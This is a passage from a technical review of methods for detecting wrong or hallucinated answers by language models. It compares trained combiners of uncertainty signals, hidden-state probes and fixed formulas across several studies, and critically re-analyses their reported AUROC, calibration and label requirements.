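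Each paragraph contains about 32 factual claims, and the combiner scores every claim separately. One of its inputs is the average probability that the ten sampled paragraphs support the claim, as estimated by a natural language inference model. For code, a language model judges whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. This judgement replaces the comparisons of meaning used for text. The combiner receives 19 signals for a short answer, 15 for a program and 8 for a claim.

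Chauhan and colleagues compared the weighted average with logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting. A random forest averages several hundred decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Gradient boosting trains trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers averaged results over 25 random splits of each dataset, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. They used the same splits to test combiners on a related dataset, where the combiners kept most of their lead.

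With all the training data, the best combiner had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings, where a setting is one model on one dataset. It also had a higher PRR in 30 of 32. The two AUROC exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigMath (0.850 for the combiner against 0.857 for the single signal) and GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA (0.782 against 0.784).

Over the 20 settings with short answers, the mean gain was 3.1 points. Gains ranged from −0.7 points to 6.6 points, with the largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenR1-Math. The average gain was highest on DROP (5.1 points), where no single signal scored above 0.72, and lowest on SimpleQA (1.7 points). For code, the gains were 1 or 2 points for all four models.

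### Choosing the combiner in advance

Chauhan and colleagues appear to have used the test answers to choose both the best single signal and the best of the four combiners. Choosing the combiner this way favours the hybrid. To show how a combiner chosen beforehand would perform, the table uses their full results to compare each combiner with the best single signal in all 32 settings, with AUROC values rounded to two decimals.

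| Combiner | Higher | Equal | Lower | Mean gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 24 | 5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Logistic regression | 25 | 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Weighted average | 24 | 6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Gradient boosting | 19 | 6 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Best of the four in each setting | 29 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |

Picking the combiner after seeing the results adds between 0.3 and 1.6 points to the mean gain. Without those points, the gain is still positive for every combiner, even though the baseline signal is still picked using the test answers, which favours it. This advantage is probably small for a team with 700 labels, which would usually identify the best signal or one nearly as good. With 100 labels, it could be larger.

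The weighted average did worst on OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it scored 0.80 and P(True) alone scored 0.86. Putting all the weight on P(True) would have matched that score. The search probably missed this solution because Optuna tried only 1,000 sets of weights for 19 signals, and few of them would put almost all the weight on one signal. The random forest scored 0.90 on the same answers.

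Logistic regression performed much better in Chauhan and colleagues' study than in the early version of Bouchard and Chauhan's study. Chauhan and colleagues tuned the penalty on large weights by cross-validation, and one form of that penalty can remove a signal by setting its weight to 0. That may explain the difference, although the models, datasets and signals also differed.

The baseline also includes hybrids such as CoCoA, which Chauhan and colleagues count as a single signal. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, CoCoA had the highest AUROC of all 19 inputs on BigMath and HotpotQA, so their statement that it is never the top-performing scorer is true only if the trained combiners also count as scorers. On BigMath, the trained combiner gained 5.8 points over CoCoA but about 7 over P(True), the best non-hybrid input.

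### How much of the gain is noise

Chauhan and colleagues report some AUROCs that cannot all come from the same calculation on the same answers. For each of the 20 short-answer settings, they give the AUROC of the best text-only signal, the best token-probability signal and the best signal overall. The best overall should never score below the best of one type, but it does in four settings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the best text-only signal scored 0.828 and the best overall 0.818. The other three gaps are between 0.001 and 0.004.

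Differences of about 1 point may therefore come from how the researchers ran the calculations, but 16 of the 20 gains are larger. Replacing the overall baseline with the highest single-signal value reported for each setting lowers the mean gain only from 3.1 to 3.0 points, but it turns the small gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA into a small loss.

The confidence intervals, mostly 1 or 2 points either way, reflect variation over 25 splits of the same questions, so they do not measure how much the result would change with new questions. This limitation matters most where a model makes few errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 94% of the BigMath questions correctly, which leaves about 60 errors, with 18 in each test part. Moving one of those 18 errors from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUROC by 1/18, or 5.6 points.

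### The number of labels

To find out how many labels a combiner needs, Chauhan and colleagues trained each one on 10% to 70% of every dataset, which is 100 to 700 answers for the short-answer sets. The weighted average often stopped improving after 100 to 200 answers. Logistic regression needed 200 to 300 in most of these settings and up to 500 on some, including OpenR1-Math. The random forest and gradient boosting kept improving for longer, and the researchers estimated that they need 300 to 500.

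They write in their summary that 100 to 200 labels are often enough for logistic regression. That holds in many settings, but it also matters how many of the labelled answers are wrong. A hundred BigMath answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash include only about six wrong ones for the combiner to learn from. GPT-4o mini has the opposite problem on SimpleQA, where only 8% of its answers are right.

For long texts, the simpler combiners' performance levelled off once they were trained on 10% to 20% of the data. On the rivers set, 10% is 50 paragraphs, or about 1,600 labelled claims. Gradient boosting got slightly worse with more data there. Its AUROC for GPT-4o mini fell from 0.674 with 20% of the data to 0.663 with 70%, which suggests it was overfitting the training claims.

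### Calibration

The best combiner had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 29 of 32 settings, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. Single signals often had much higher ECEs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, the six signals computed from one answer's token probabilities had ECEs between 0.55 and 0.64, because the model assigned high probabilities to its answers and got 69% of them wrong. Logistic regression had an ECE of 0.08 and the random forest 0.05.

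Most of this improvement appears to come from the labels rather than from combining signals. The weighted average uses the same signals, but it is tuned only for the order of its scores. Its ECE on those SimpleQA answers was 0.42, and it beat the best-calibrated single signal in only 4 of the 32 settings. Only the combiners that learn directly to predict whether an answer is right are well calibrated. Chauhan and colleagues did not calibrate the single signals on the same labels, so their comparison does not isolate the benefit of combining.

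The signal with the lowest ECE was not always good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpenR1-Math, a consistency signal based on word embeddings had an ECE of 0.02, slightly lower than any combiner's, but its AUROC was only 0.64, against 0.90 for the random forest. The model was right 89% of the time on this set, and the signal's ECE was probably low because it scored almost every answer close to 0.9.

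### Results with limited access

Chauhan and colleagues trained combiners on two smaller sets of signals for the short-answer datasets. The text-only set, for systems without token probabilities, contains the consistency signals and verbalized confidence. The other set, for systems without the budget for ten extra samples, contains six signals from the token probabilities of a single answer. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the 20 settings, with gains calculated before rounding.

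| Signals available | Best single signal | Best combiner | Mean gain, in points | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 0.7 | 11 of 20 |
| Text only | 0.758 | 0.787 | 2.8 | 19 of 20 |
| All 19 | 0.788 | 0.819 | 3.1 | 18 of 20 |

Combining the six token-probability signals hardly helps. All six summarise the same list of probabilities, for example by its mean or its minimum, so they probably overlap too much. The text-only signals compare answers in several ways, from exact wording to similarity of meaning. Combining them improves on the best text-only signal by almost as much as combining all 19 signals improves on the best of the 19.

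In Chauhan and colleagues' experiments, the text-only combiner was only about as good as the best of the 19 signals by itself (AUROC 0.787 against 0.788). They conclude that text-only combiners are nearly as effective as full ones, but the full combiner's AUROC was 3.3 points higher on average, slightly more than its entire gain over the best single signal. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text-only combiner scored 0.785, while P(True) alone scored 0.861. A team that can get token probabilities would do better to add P(True) than to rely on text alone.

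HotpotQA is an exception for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the text-only combiner scoring 0.857 and the full combiner 0.822. More signals can hurt when there are few errors to learn from, and here the combiner had to learn how to use 19 signals from about 49 errors in the training data. However, the single-signal values for the same setting are inconsistent, which suggests that part of the difference comes from the calculations.

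### Who ran the experiments

Bouchard and Chauhan wrote their 2025 study at CVS Health, an American healthcare company, and both also co-wrote the 2026 study. With other colleagues, they publish uqlm, a free Python package that computes the signals and combines them in a weighted average. By default, it uses the same signals as BSDetector. Chauhan and colleagues used uqlm for the weighted average and the scikit-learn library for the other three combiners.

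The two studies share authors, code and many choices of signals, so the second is not an independent confirmation of the first. In the 2026 results, however, the random forest and logistic regression both had larger average gains than the package's own combiner. Bakman and colleagues, at the University of Southern California and the University of Birmingham, independently reached a similar conclusion, that a linear combiner trained on 100 labels usually gains a few points.

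### Adding the model's record on similar questions

The combiners described so far use only signals about the answer being scored. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) also uses information about how the model did on similar questions. The paper notes that the labels this requires should already be available, since nobody should deploy an uncertainty score without first testing it on labelled answers.

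The method divides the labelled answers into a training set and a reference set. For each question, it finds the k most similar questions in the reference set by comparing embeddings. The classifier then receives 2k + 4 features in addition to the uncertainty scores: the labels of the k neighbours, their similarities to the question, and the mean and standard deviation of each list.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the three nearest reference questions ask for the capitals of New Zealand, Canada and Turkey, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The model answered the first correctly but named the largest city for the other two. The mean correctness is 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.58, and the mean similarity is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model now answers "Sydney" in all its samples, the consistency signals suggest that it is confident, but its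 poor record on similar questions is a reason to doubt the answer.

Neighbour features may help detect errors that a model repeats in every sample, but only if the model's errors cluster by topic and the reference set covers the topic. When the nearest questions are not very similar to the new one, the similarity features let the classifier give their labels less weight.

Mbacke and colleagues report that their classifiers consistently outperformed existing uncertainty scores across datasets and models and gave calibrated probabilities. No type of classifier was best on every task, as Chauhan and colleagues also found. Adding the full embedding of the question did not consistently improve performance. Mbacke and colleagues suspect that using so many additional numbers would require a more complex classifier and more training data.

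Unlike the original uncertainty scores, the classifier is trained on labels and uses features of the neighbours from the reference set. Any gain over those scores therefore includes the benefit of training. The effect of the neighbours is the difference between the classifier with their features and the same classifier without them, which is the same kind of trained combiner as the others in these experiments.

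The researchers also argue that extra informative features cannot worsen calibration and may improve it. That argument concerns an ideal classifier, which outputs the exact probability of a correct answer given its features. Such a classifier is perfectly calibrated with any features, so the neighbours can improve only its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A real classifier, trained on limited data, can become less well calibrated as it gets more features.

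The neighbour features depend only on the question, so they are the same for two candidate answers to it, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney". The classifier has to separate the two answers by their uncertainty scores.

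## Experiments that add the model's internal states

Most of the signals in the trained combiners came from a model's text and token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model can also read its hidden activations, and a probe on those activations is often the strongest single signal. The question is how much the other signals add to the probe.

### Averaging a probe with the model's own answer

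*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compares two ways of choosing between a right and a wrong answer. One is to query the model and take the answer to which it gives the higher probability, and the other is to train a linear probe on the last layer's activations to estimate which answer is correct.

The two methods often disagreed, and the researchers sorted the disagreements into three types.

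- In confabulation, the query is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the query is confident and wrong, while the probe is confident and right. The researchers use the word because earlier papers did, and they make no claim that the model intends to mislead.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the query on others.

Deception was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements, where the probe also made many errors. On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and SciQ (science exam questions), the query was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse.

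The probe's advantage came largely from better calibration. If the query gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 and the probe gives the right answer 0.60, an equal average picks the wrong answer, 0.675 to 0.325, because the query is overconfident. The average picks the right answer only if the probe's weight is above 0.82. On another question, the query gives the right answer 0.90 and the probe gives the wrong one 0.55. The average is then right if the probe's weight is below 0.89. A weight of 0.85 therefore gets both questions right, although the query and the probe each get one wrong.

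The researchers chose the weight for each dataset on 500 labelled examples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Dataset | Model | Query | Probe | Weighted average | Gain over probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no improvement | none |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 0.2 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 | 1.9 |
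| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no improvement | none |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 0.3 |

The average helped most on SciQ, where the query was fairly accurate by itself. The SciQ gains were only a third to two-fifths of the probe's lead over the query, although the researchers describe them as nearly as large. On CREAK, the query did little better than guessing, so it had almost no information to add. The researchers used a single prompt template for each experiment and expect better prompts to change the results, especially on CREAK.

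The probe also had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the query, it was trained on labelled answers. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, querying the fine-tuned model beat probing the original by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 on BoolQ.

### Four signals from one run

In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) combined four kinds of internal signal from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. All four come from the run that produces the answer, so they require no extra samples.

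- The hidden state is the list of activations at layer 17, the layer that worked best on validation data.
- The token-probability signal has five numbers per token: the probability of the chosen token, its negative logarithm, the entropy over possible next tokens, the highest probability, and the gap between the two highest. The model always chose the most probable token, so the first and fourth numbers are the same for every token of the answer.
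- The residual-stream signal describes how each layer changes the activations. Each layer adds the output of an attention block and a feed-forward block to a running total. For each addition, the signal records its size and how much it raises the score of the chosen token.
- The attention signal measures how strongly the answer, the question and any retrieved passages attend to one another, and whether that attention is concentrated on a few tokens or spread over many.

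A small neural network called an encoder turns these numbers into a probability that the answer is correct. An encoder can use one or more of the four signals, which gives 15 possible encoders. If it uses several, it combines their values at each token before it processes the sequence. This method, called early fusion, lets the encoder learn, for example, that a low probability matters more at a token with scattered attention.

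Late fusion combines several finished encoders. A second small network takes their scores, the differences between those scores, and their internal summaries, and produces one final estimate. To choose the encoders, Liu and colleagues started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the validation questions, stopping when the best addition gained less than 0.05 points. They call the resulting detector BEATRICE.

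The training data came from 30,000 questions in HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, three datasets that require combining several facts. That is far more than the few hundred labelled answers used by the combiners of output signals. A larger Qwen model graded every answer with three different prompts, and the researchers kept only the answers that received the same verdict all three times. When they checked 100 of these labels by hand, they agreed with 98.

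The researchers tested the detector in two settings. In the closed-book setting, the model answered from memory and got 29% of the test questions right. In the other, it first read the supporting passages that come with the datasets and got about 78% right. The table shows the AUROC on 1,500 test questions from the same three datasets.

| Detector | Closed-book | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state alone | 0.834 | 0.929 |
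| Combination of encoders without the hidden state | 0.832 | 0.910 |
| One encoder with all four signals | 0.839 | 0.927 |
| Four single-signal encoders, late fusion | 0.837 | 0.929 |
| Selected encoders, late fusion | 0.839 | 0.932 |
| All encoders, late fusion | 0.841 | 0.931 |

The hidden state was by far the strongest single signal. The other three together nearly matched it in the closed-book setting, but were 1.9 points behind when the model had passages. In both settings, the encoder that did best on the validation questions used three signals. With passages, adding the fourth lowered the score by 0.5 points, to slightly below that of the hidden state alone. In the closed-book setting, adding it left the score unchanged.

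The gain from combining is small in both settings. In a separate analysis that resampled the test questions, the selected combination beat the hidden state by 0.7 points closed-book (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4) and by 0.5 points with passages (−0.1 to 1.1). The gains were larger, up to 2.1 points, on datasets the detector was not trained on.

The paper's main comparison is with earlier detectors, including SAPLMA, the probe that Bakman and colleagues also used. SAPLMA scored 0.795 closed-book and 0.892 with passages. BEATRICE beat it by 4.4 points closed-book and 4.0 with passages, but the encoder that uses only the hidden state beat SAPLMA by 3.9 and 3.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better way of reading the activations, and combining signals added only 0.5 and 0.3 points.

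When the model was given passages, the selection process also kept one closed-book encoder, which estimates how likely the model is to be right before it reads any passage. Leaving this encoder out lowered the AUROC only from 0.932 to 0.931. On a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, nine of the ten best combinations with passages had no closed-book encoder.

### Why counting corrected mistakes overstates the gain

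Liu and colleagues also measured how often one signal is right when another is wrong. Each of the three weaker signals correctly classified between a third and a half of the cases that the hidden state got wrong. The researchers conclude that the signals are complementary and that a detector using all of them could improve on the hidden state alone.

However, a random detector would do at least as well on this measure. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flags as many answers as are wrong. The number of wrong answers it misses therefore equals the number of right answers it flags. In the closed-book test, about 71% of answers are wrong. Suppose a detector flagged 71% of answers at random. Among the hidden-state detector's mistakes, it would catch 71% of the missed wrong answers and leave unflagged 29% of the wrongly flagged right ones. Since the two groups are the same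 size, it would correct 50% of the mistakes on average.

A share below 50% means that the weaker signal makes some of the same mistakes as the hidden state. A weaker signal can be right in many cases where the stronger one is wrong and still not improve the combined prediction. Under the normal model, a signal with an AUROC of 0.611 adds nothing to one with 0.760 if their within-class correlation is 0.4. Yet when half the answers are wrong, the weaker signal is right on about 39% of the answers that the stronger signal misjudges, which is within the range that the researchers measured.

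The count leaves out the new mistakes that the weaker signal would introduce. Suppose the hidden state misclassifies 200 of 1,000 answers, and a weaker signal misclassifies 300 but gets 80 of those 200 right. The weaker signal then shares 120 mistakes with the hidden state and makes 180 new ones. The two signals disagree on 260 answers, and the hidden state is right on 180 of them.

If a combiner always picked the correct signal, it would correct all 80 mistakes and raise accuracy from 80% to 88%. If it always followed the weaker signal, accuracy would fall to 70%. A real combiner has only the scores, so it has to find disagreements where the weaker signal is usually right. For example, if it finds 40 such disagreements and the weaker signal is right on 24 of them, switching to the weaker signal corrects 24 mistakes and causes 16, which raises accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, a tenth of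 the possible gain.

Another experiment measured how the trained encoders use the weaker signals. The researchers replaced one signal with its average value, then counted how often the encoder's verdict changed and how often the original verdict had been right. The table gives both figures for the three weaker signals.

| Signal replaced | Closed-book: verdicts changed | Closed-book: original right | With passages: verdicts changed | With passages: original right |
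|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 3.9% | 74.6% | 2.8% | 58.3% |
| Residual stream | 12.0% | 55.6% | 7.4% | 89.7% |
| Attention | 3.4% | 56.9% | 6.5% | 80.9% |

Attention changed 34 verdicts per 1,000 closed-book answers, improving about 19 and worsening about 15, a net gain of only 4 or 5. With passages, it changed 65, improving about 53 and worsening about 12. These figures overstate what attention adds, because they come from an encoder that had learned to rely on all its signals, and one trained without attention could partly compensate for its absence.

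The weaker signals mostly changed the encoder's verdict when it was undecided. With passages, between 79% and 94% of the changes the researchers plotted came when the chance of a correct answer, estimated from the other signals, was between about 27% and 73%. The weaker signals will therefore seldom change the verdict of an encoder that is confident and wrong because of the hidden state.

The attention signal favours answers that appear word for word in the passages, which is a weakness because 34% of the wrong answers in the test did. In those cases, only 11% of the changes that attention caused were right.

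### Semantic entropy and hesitant wording

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined semantic entropy with verbal uncertainty, which is how hesitant an answer sounds. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". Another language model rates how hesitant each sampled answer sounds, and the ratings are averaged, so the tested model does not have to state its confidence as a number.

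A logistic regression on the two signals predicts whether an answer is a hallucination. The table compares the regression with the better signal alone.

| Dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | Verbal uncertainty | Combined | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 | 0.5 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 | 1.5 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 | 1.9 |
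| NQ-Open | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 | 0.7 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 | 3.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 | 0.5 |
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 | 4.5 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 2.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 | −0.2 |

The average gain is 1.8 points. Ji and colleagues emphasise the average 5.5-point improvement over semantic entropy alone, but much of it comes from Qwen on PopQA, where semantic entropy was close to guessing. The combined detector was more accurate than the better single signal in only two of the nine cases.

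Refusals may explain part of the gain on PopQA. The researchers count a refusal such as "I don't know" as not hallucinated, and Llama refused 43% of the PopQA questions, compared with 5% on TriviaQA. A very hesitant answer on PopQA is therefore often a refusal and counts as not hallucinated, while a mildly hesitant one may well be wrong. A search for refusal phrases might provide some of the same information.

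The two uncertainties were also weakly correlated on PopQA, at 0.05 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. Llama had the largest gain in the table and Qwen had none, so low correlation did not guarantee a gain.

This method needs several samples per question. To avoid this, the researchers trained linear probes to predict both uncertainties from the hidden activations at the last token of the question, before the model writes an answer. With Llama, using the probes lowered the combined detector's AUROC from 0.797 to 0.735 on TriviaQA, from 0.660 to 0.572 on NQ-Open and from 0.757 to 0.748 on PopQA. Some loss is expected, because the probes cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

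The two probes together still did better than an earlier method that trains one probe to predict semantic entropy, by 3.1 to 6.7 points. Without results for the verbal probe alone, it is impossible to tell how much of that lead comes from combining the two probes.

### A formula for hidden states and token entropy

The gains described so far relied on labelled answers. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* proposes a formula that needs no labels, Global-Local Uncertainty (GLU). It multiplies a token-level score by a measure of how widely the model's hidden states spread out as the model writes an answer.

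To measure the spread, the method calculates the similarity between the hidden states of every pair of tokens in the answer. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix show how the states are distributed over different directions. The method scales them into shares that add up to 1. A two-token answer has shares such as 0.9 and 0.1 if its states point in nearly the same direction, or 0.5 and 0.5 if they point in unrelated directions. The entropy is the negative logarithm of the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.20 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Dividing it by 1 + ln T, where T is the number of tokens, makes answers of different lengths comparable and gives 0.12 and 0.41. S is the average of this value over all layers.

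The token-level score u multiplies the entropy of the next-token probabilities by a second term, which is higher when the model's raw scores for the likeliest tokens are low. It is averaged over the most uncertain tokens in the answer. The final uncertainty is

GLU = (1 + S) · u.

If both answers have u = 0.40, their scores are 0.45 and 0.56, so the one with scattered hidden states counts as less reliable.

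The researchers designed the formula to catch wrong answers that have low token entropy. But S lies between 0 and 1, so it can at most double the token score. An answer with u = 0.05 scores at most 0.10, so it always ranks below an answer with u = 0.30, which scores at least 0.30. The hidden states can change the order of two answers only if their token scores differ by less than a factor of two, so the most confident errors will usually keep their low scores.

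The experiments covered Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9B, an Arabic-English model, on six datasets each. GLU had the highest mean AUROC, 0.676, compared with 0.655 for the average log-probability and 0.654 for P(True). The paper reports that GLU came first in 13 of 18 settings, but that count compares it with only two of the four baselines. Against all four, GLU came first or tied for first in nine settings. On long answers, its AUROC was 0.496 with Qwen and 0.358 with Gemma, no better than guessing.

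The study does not test the token score alone, so the effect of the hidden states is hard to isolate. The closest comparison suggests that the effect is small. One variant of GLU replaces u with a token score like that of LogTokU, a baseline that does not use the spread of hidden states. The variant and LogTokU both had a mean AUROC of 0.574.

The researchers also conclude that multiplying the two signals works better than adding them, because the sum scored only 0.621. In the formulas as printed, however, u is negative for uncertain answers while S is positive. A larger S correctly makes the product more negative, but it raises the sum, so the two signals partly cancel out. The test therefore does not compare the product with a sum in which both signals point the same way.

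Probes trained on labelled answers usually did better than GLU. In a comparison on three datasets, the best trained detector beat GLU in eight of nine cases, by 0.1 to 18.5 points. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where GLU scored 0.834 and the best trained detector scored 0.812.

### Baselines that use no internal states

A detector based on internal states may end up relying on a much simpler signal. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, using models that describe images. The task was to detect objects mentioned in the description that were not in the image. They compared seven detection methods with a single number, the position of the object's first token in the description.

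An object's position in the description worked surprisingly well as a predictor because models tend to invent objects late in a description. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone had an AUROC of 0.832, and the best of the seven methods had 0.834. Dividing the position by the length of the description raised the AUROC to 0.846, higher than all seven methods. Averaged over six models, this adjusted position scored 0.805, compared with 0.813 for the best method.

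Some methods also depended directly on an object's position. When the researchers deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it closer to the start, the scores of two attention-based methods fell, and position accounted for 93% and 98% of the drop. When they asked LLaVA to describe the least obvious objects first, invented objects appeared earlier, and both methods fell to near chance.

The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the position and added the seven methods in groups. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well a detector finds the invented objects. Random guessing scores about 0.23 here.

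| Signals in the logistic regression | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position and two attention-based methods | 0.53 |
| Adding two methods that compare image and text activations | 0.61 |
| Adding a method based on the image activations alone | 0.66 |
| Adding two token-probability methods | 0.71 |

The attention-based methods added nothing to position, as we would expect since they depend on it. The token-probability methods had the lowest AUROCs of the seven, at 0.722 and 0.736, but still improved the combination. All the signals together reached an AUROC of 0.89, 6 points more than position alone and about 4 more than the adjusted position. The amounts in the table depend on the order in which the researchers added the methods.

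Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on their question-answering data, training classifiers only on the text of the question, the answer and any passages. In the closed-book setting, a fine-tuned text model with 110 million parameters scored 0.831, compared with 0.834 for the hidden state alone and 0.839 for the selected combination. With passages, logistic regression on word frequencies scored 0.901, compared with 0.932 for the combination.

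On questions like those in the training data, much of the information in the internal signals is therefore also in the text. The gap was much wider on other datasets, which suggests that the text classifiers had partly learned which kinds of answers tend to be right in the training datasets.

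## Comparisons of single signals, fixed formulas and trained combiners side by side

Most of the experiments so far compare a hybrid with single signals. A team choosing a method also needs to know how a fixed formula compares with a trained combiner on the same answers, and whether a hybrid does as well for other researchers as for its designers. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY ran 13 methods on answers by GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B to seven sets of questions. The sets are AmbigQA, HotpotQA, SQuAD, Financial Summaries, the handwritten cheques, AA Omni Finance (short questions about finance and law) and Long-Text QA (questions about regulatory and financial documents).

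Six of the datasets have only 154 to 200 questions, and Long-Text QA has 30. Llama cannot read images of cheques, and all its answers on Long-Text QA contained hallucinations, so only 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset have an AUROC.

### Gated and Stacked

Pawar and colleagues designed two trained combiners, Gated and Stacked. Both use ten samples per question and the token probabilities of each. For every sample, the researchers calculate up to 33 numbers, such as the lowest token probability, the gap between the two most probable tokens and the length of the text. They summarise each number over the ten samples, for example by its mean and spread.

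Gated is a routing rule based on the number of clusters of meaning among the samples. If there are at least two, the score is the semantic entropy. If there is only one, semantic entropy is zero, and a logistic regression on 14 of the token features estimates the probability of a hallucination. This regression trains only on single-cluster questions.

Gated's two branches produce numbers on different scales, and the formula does not make them comparable. Semantic entropy over ten samples can reach 2.30, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. If eight samples for one question agree and two give another answer, the entropy is 0.50. If all ten samples for a second question agree and the regression estimates a hallucination probability of 0.60, Gated ranks the second question as more doubtful than the first.

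Stacked uses both kinds of signal for every question. It standardises the token features and two to four semantic features, such as the entropy and the number of clusters. Principal component analysis then replaces them with at most 15 weighted sums that preserve as much of their variation as possible, and a logistic regression turns these sums into a score. The principal component analysis does not use the labels, so it can discard a useful semantic feature if most of the variation is among the many token features.

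The researchers tested both combiners by five-fold cross-validation, so even the largest sets provide only 160 training questions.

### Which methods lead

The main alternatives to trained combiners that need no training labels are CoCoA and the likelihood signal TopK. A trained combiner had the highest AUROC on four of the seven datasets with GPT-4.1-mini, four of five with Llama, and three of seven with GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.4, methods without training labels had the highest AUROC on five datasets and tied on a sixth.

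The table averages the published AUROC values over the five text datasets that all four models share, because counting how often each method leads gives small and large differences the same weight. Such a count also includes leads with scores close to guessing, such as Stacked's AUROC of 0.523 with Llama on Financial Summaries. The table uses the same version of each method throughout. For Gated and Stacked, that version's semantic entropy includes a correction for meanings that ten samples may have missed.

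| Model | TopK (likelihood) | Von Neumann entropy (consistency) | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.619 | 0.565 | 0.623 | 0.633 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.557 | 0.479 | 0.550 | 0.558 | 0.623 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.623 | 0.648 | 0.588 | 0.617 |

Stacked beat TopK by about 2 points with GPT-4.1-mini, 7 with Llama and 4 with GPT-5.1, but lost to it by about 5 with GPT-5.4. CoCoA stayed within about 2 points of TopK for every model.

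Part of the loss with GPT-5.4 comes from calculating these AUROC values on pooled scores from five separately trained classifiers, whose scales can differ. When the researchers calculated the AUROC within each fifth of the data and averaged the results, Stacked's deficit on the same five datasets shrank to about 3 points.

Limited access to token probabilities may explain another part. GPT-5.4's interface returned the probability of only one candidate per token, so Stacked had no information about the alternatives. In a separate test on AA Omni Finance, keeping one candidate instead of three lowered the average AUROC of the Stacked versions from 0.741 to 0.634. The same change made no difference on SQuAD, but Stacked still did much worse there with GPT-5.4 (0.678) than with GPT-4.1-mini (0.758). With GPT-5.4, TopK also lost its entropy term and could use only the variation in average log-probability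 between samples, yet it was still the best method on three of the seven datasets.

The results behind these averages also vary widely between tasks. With GPT-4.1-mini on the cheques, Stacked reached 0.760 and the best single signal 0.600. A misread digit hardly changes the meaning of an answer, but the model may give nearly equal probabilities to two digits at that position, and Stacked takes the gap between those probabilities as a feature. On AmbigQA with the same model, the best version of Stacked reached 0.560, compared with 0.652 for Von Neumann entropy alone.

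The best version of Stacked was within 5 points of the leading method in 20 of 26 comparisons and within 2 points in 16. Pawar and colleagues therefore recommend it as a starting point for teams that have labelled answers from their task. The comparison with TopK somewhat favours Stacked, because the best of its three versions was chosen after seeing the results, while TopK had only one version.

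### How stable the rankings are

The results for GPT-4.1-mini include 95% confidence intervals, calculated by resampling the questions 2,000 times. On every dataset, the best method's interval overlaps the interval of at least one other method. On AA Omni Finance, for example, Stacked scored 0.746 (0.67 to 0.82) and TopK 0.735 (0.66 to 0.81).

Two methods can differ in quality even when their intervals overlap. Both methods score the same questions, so an interval for the difference between them would usually be narrower than the separate intervals suggest. On SQuAD, the advantage of a trained combiner over single signals is clear without that calculation, because Stacked's interval runs from 0.68 to 0.83 and no single signal's interval extends above 0.64.

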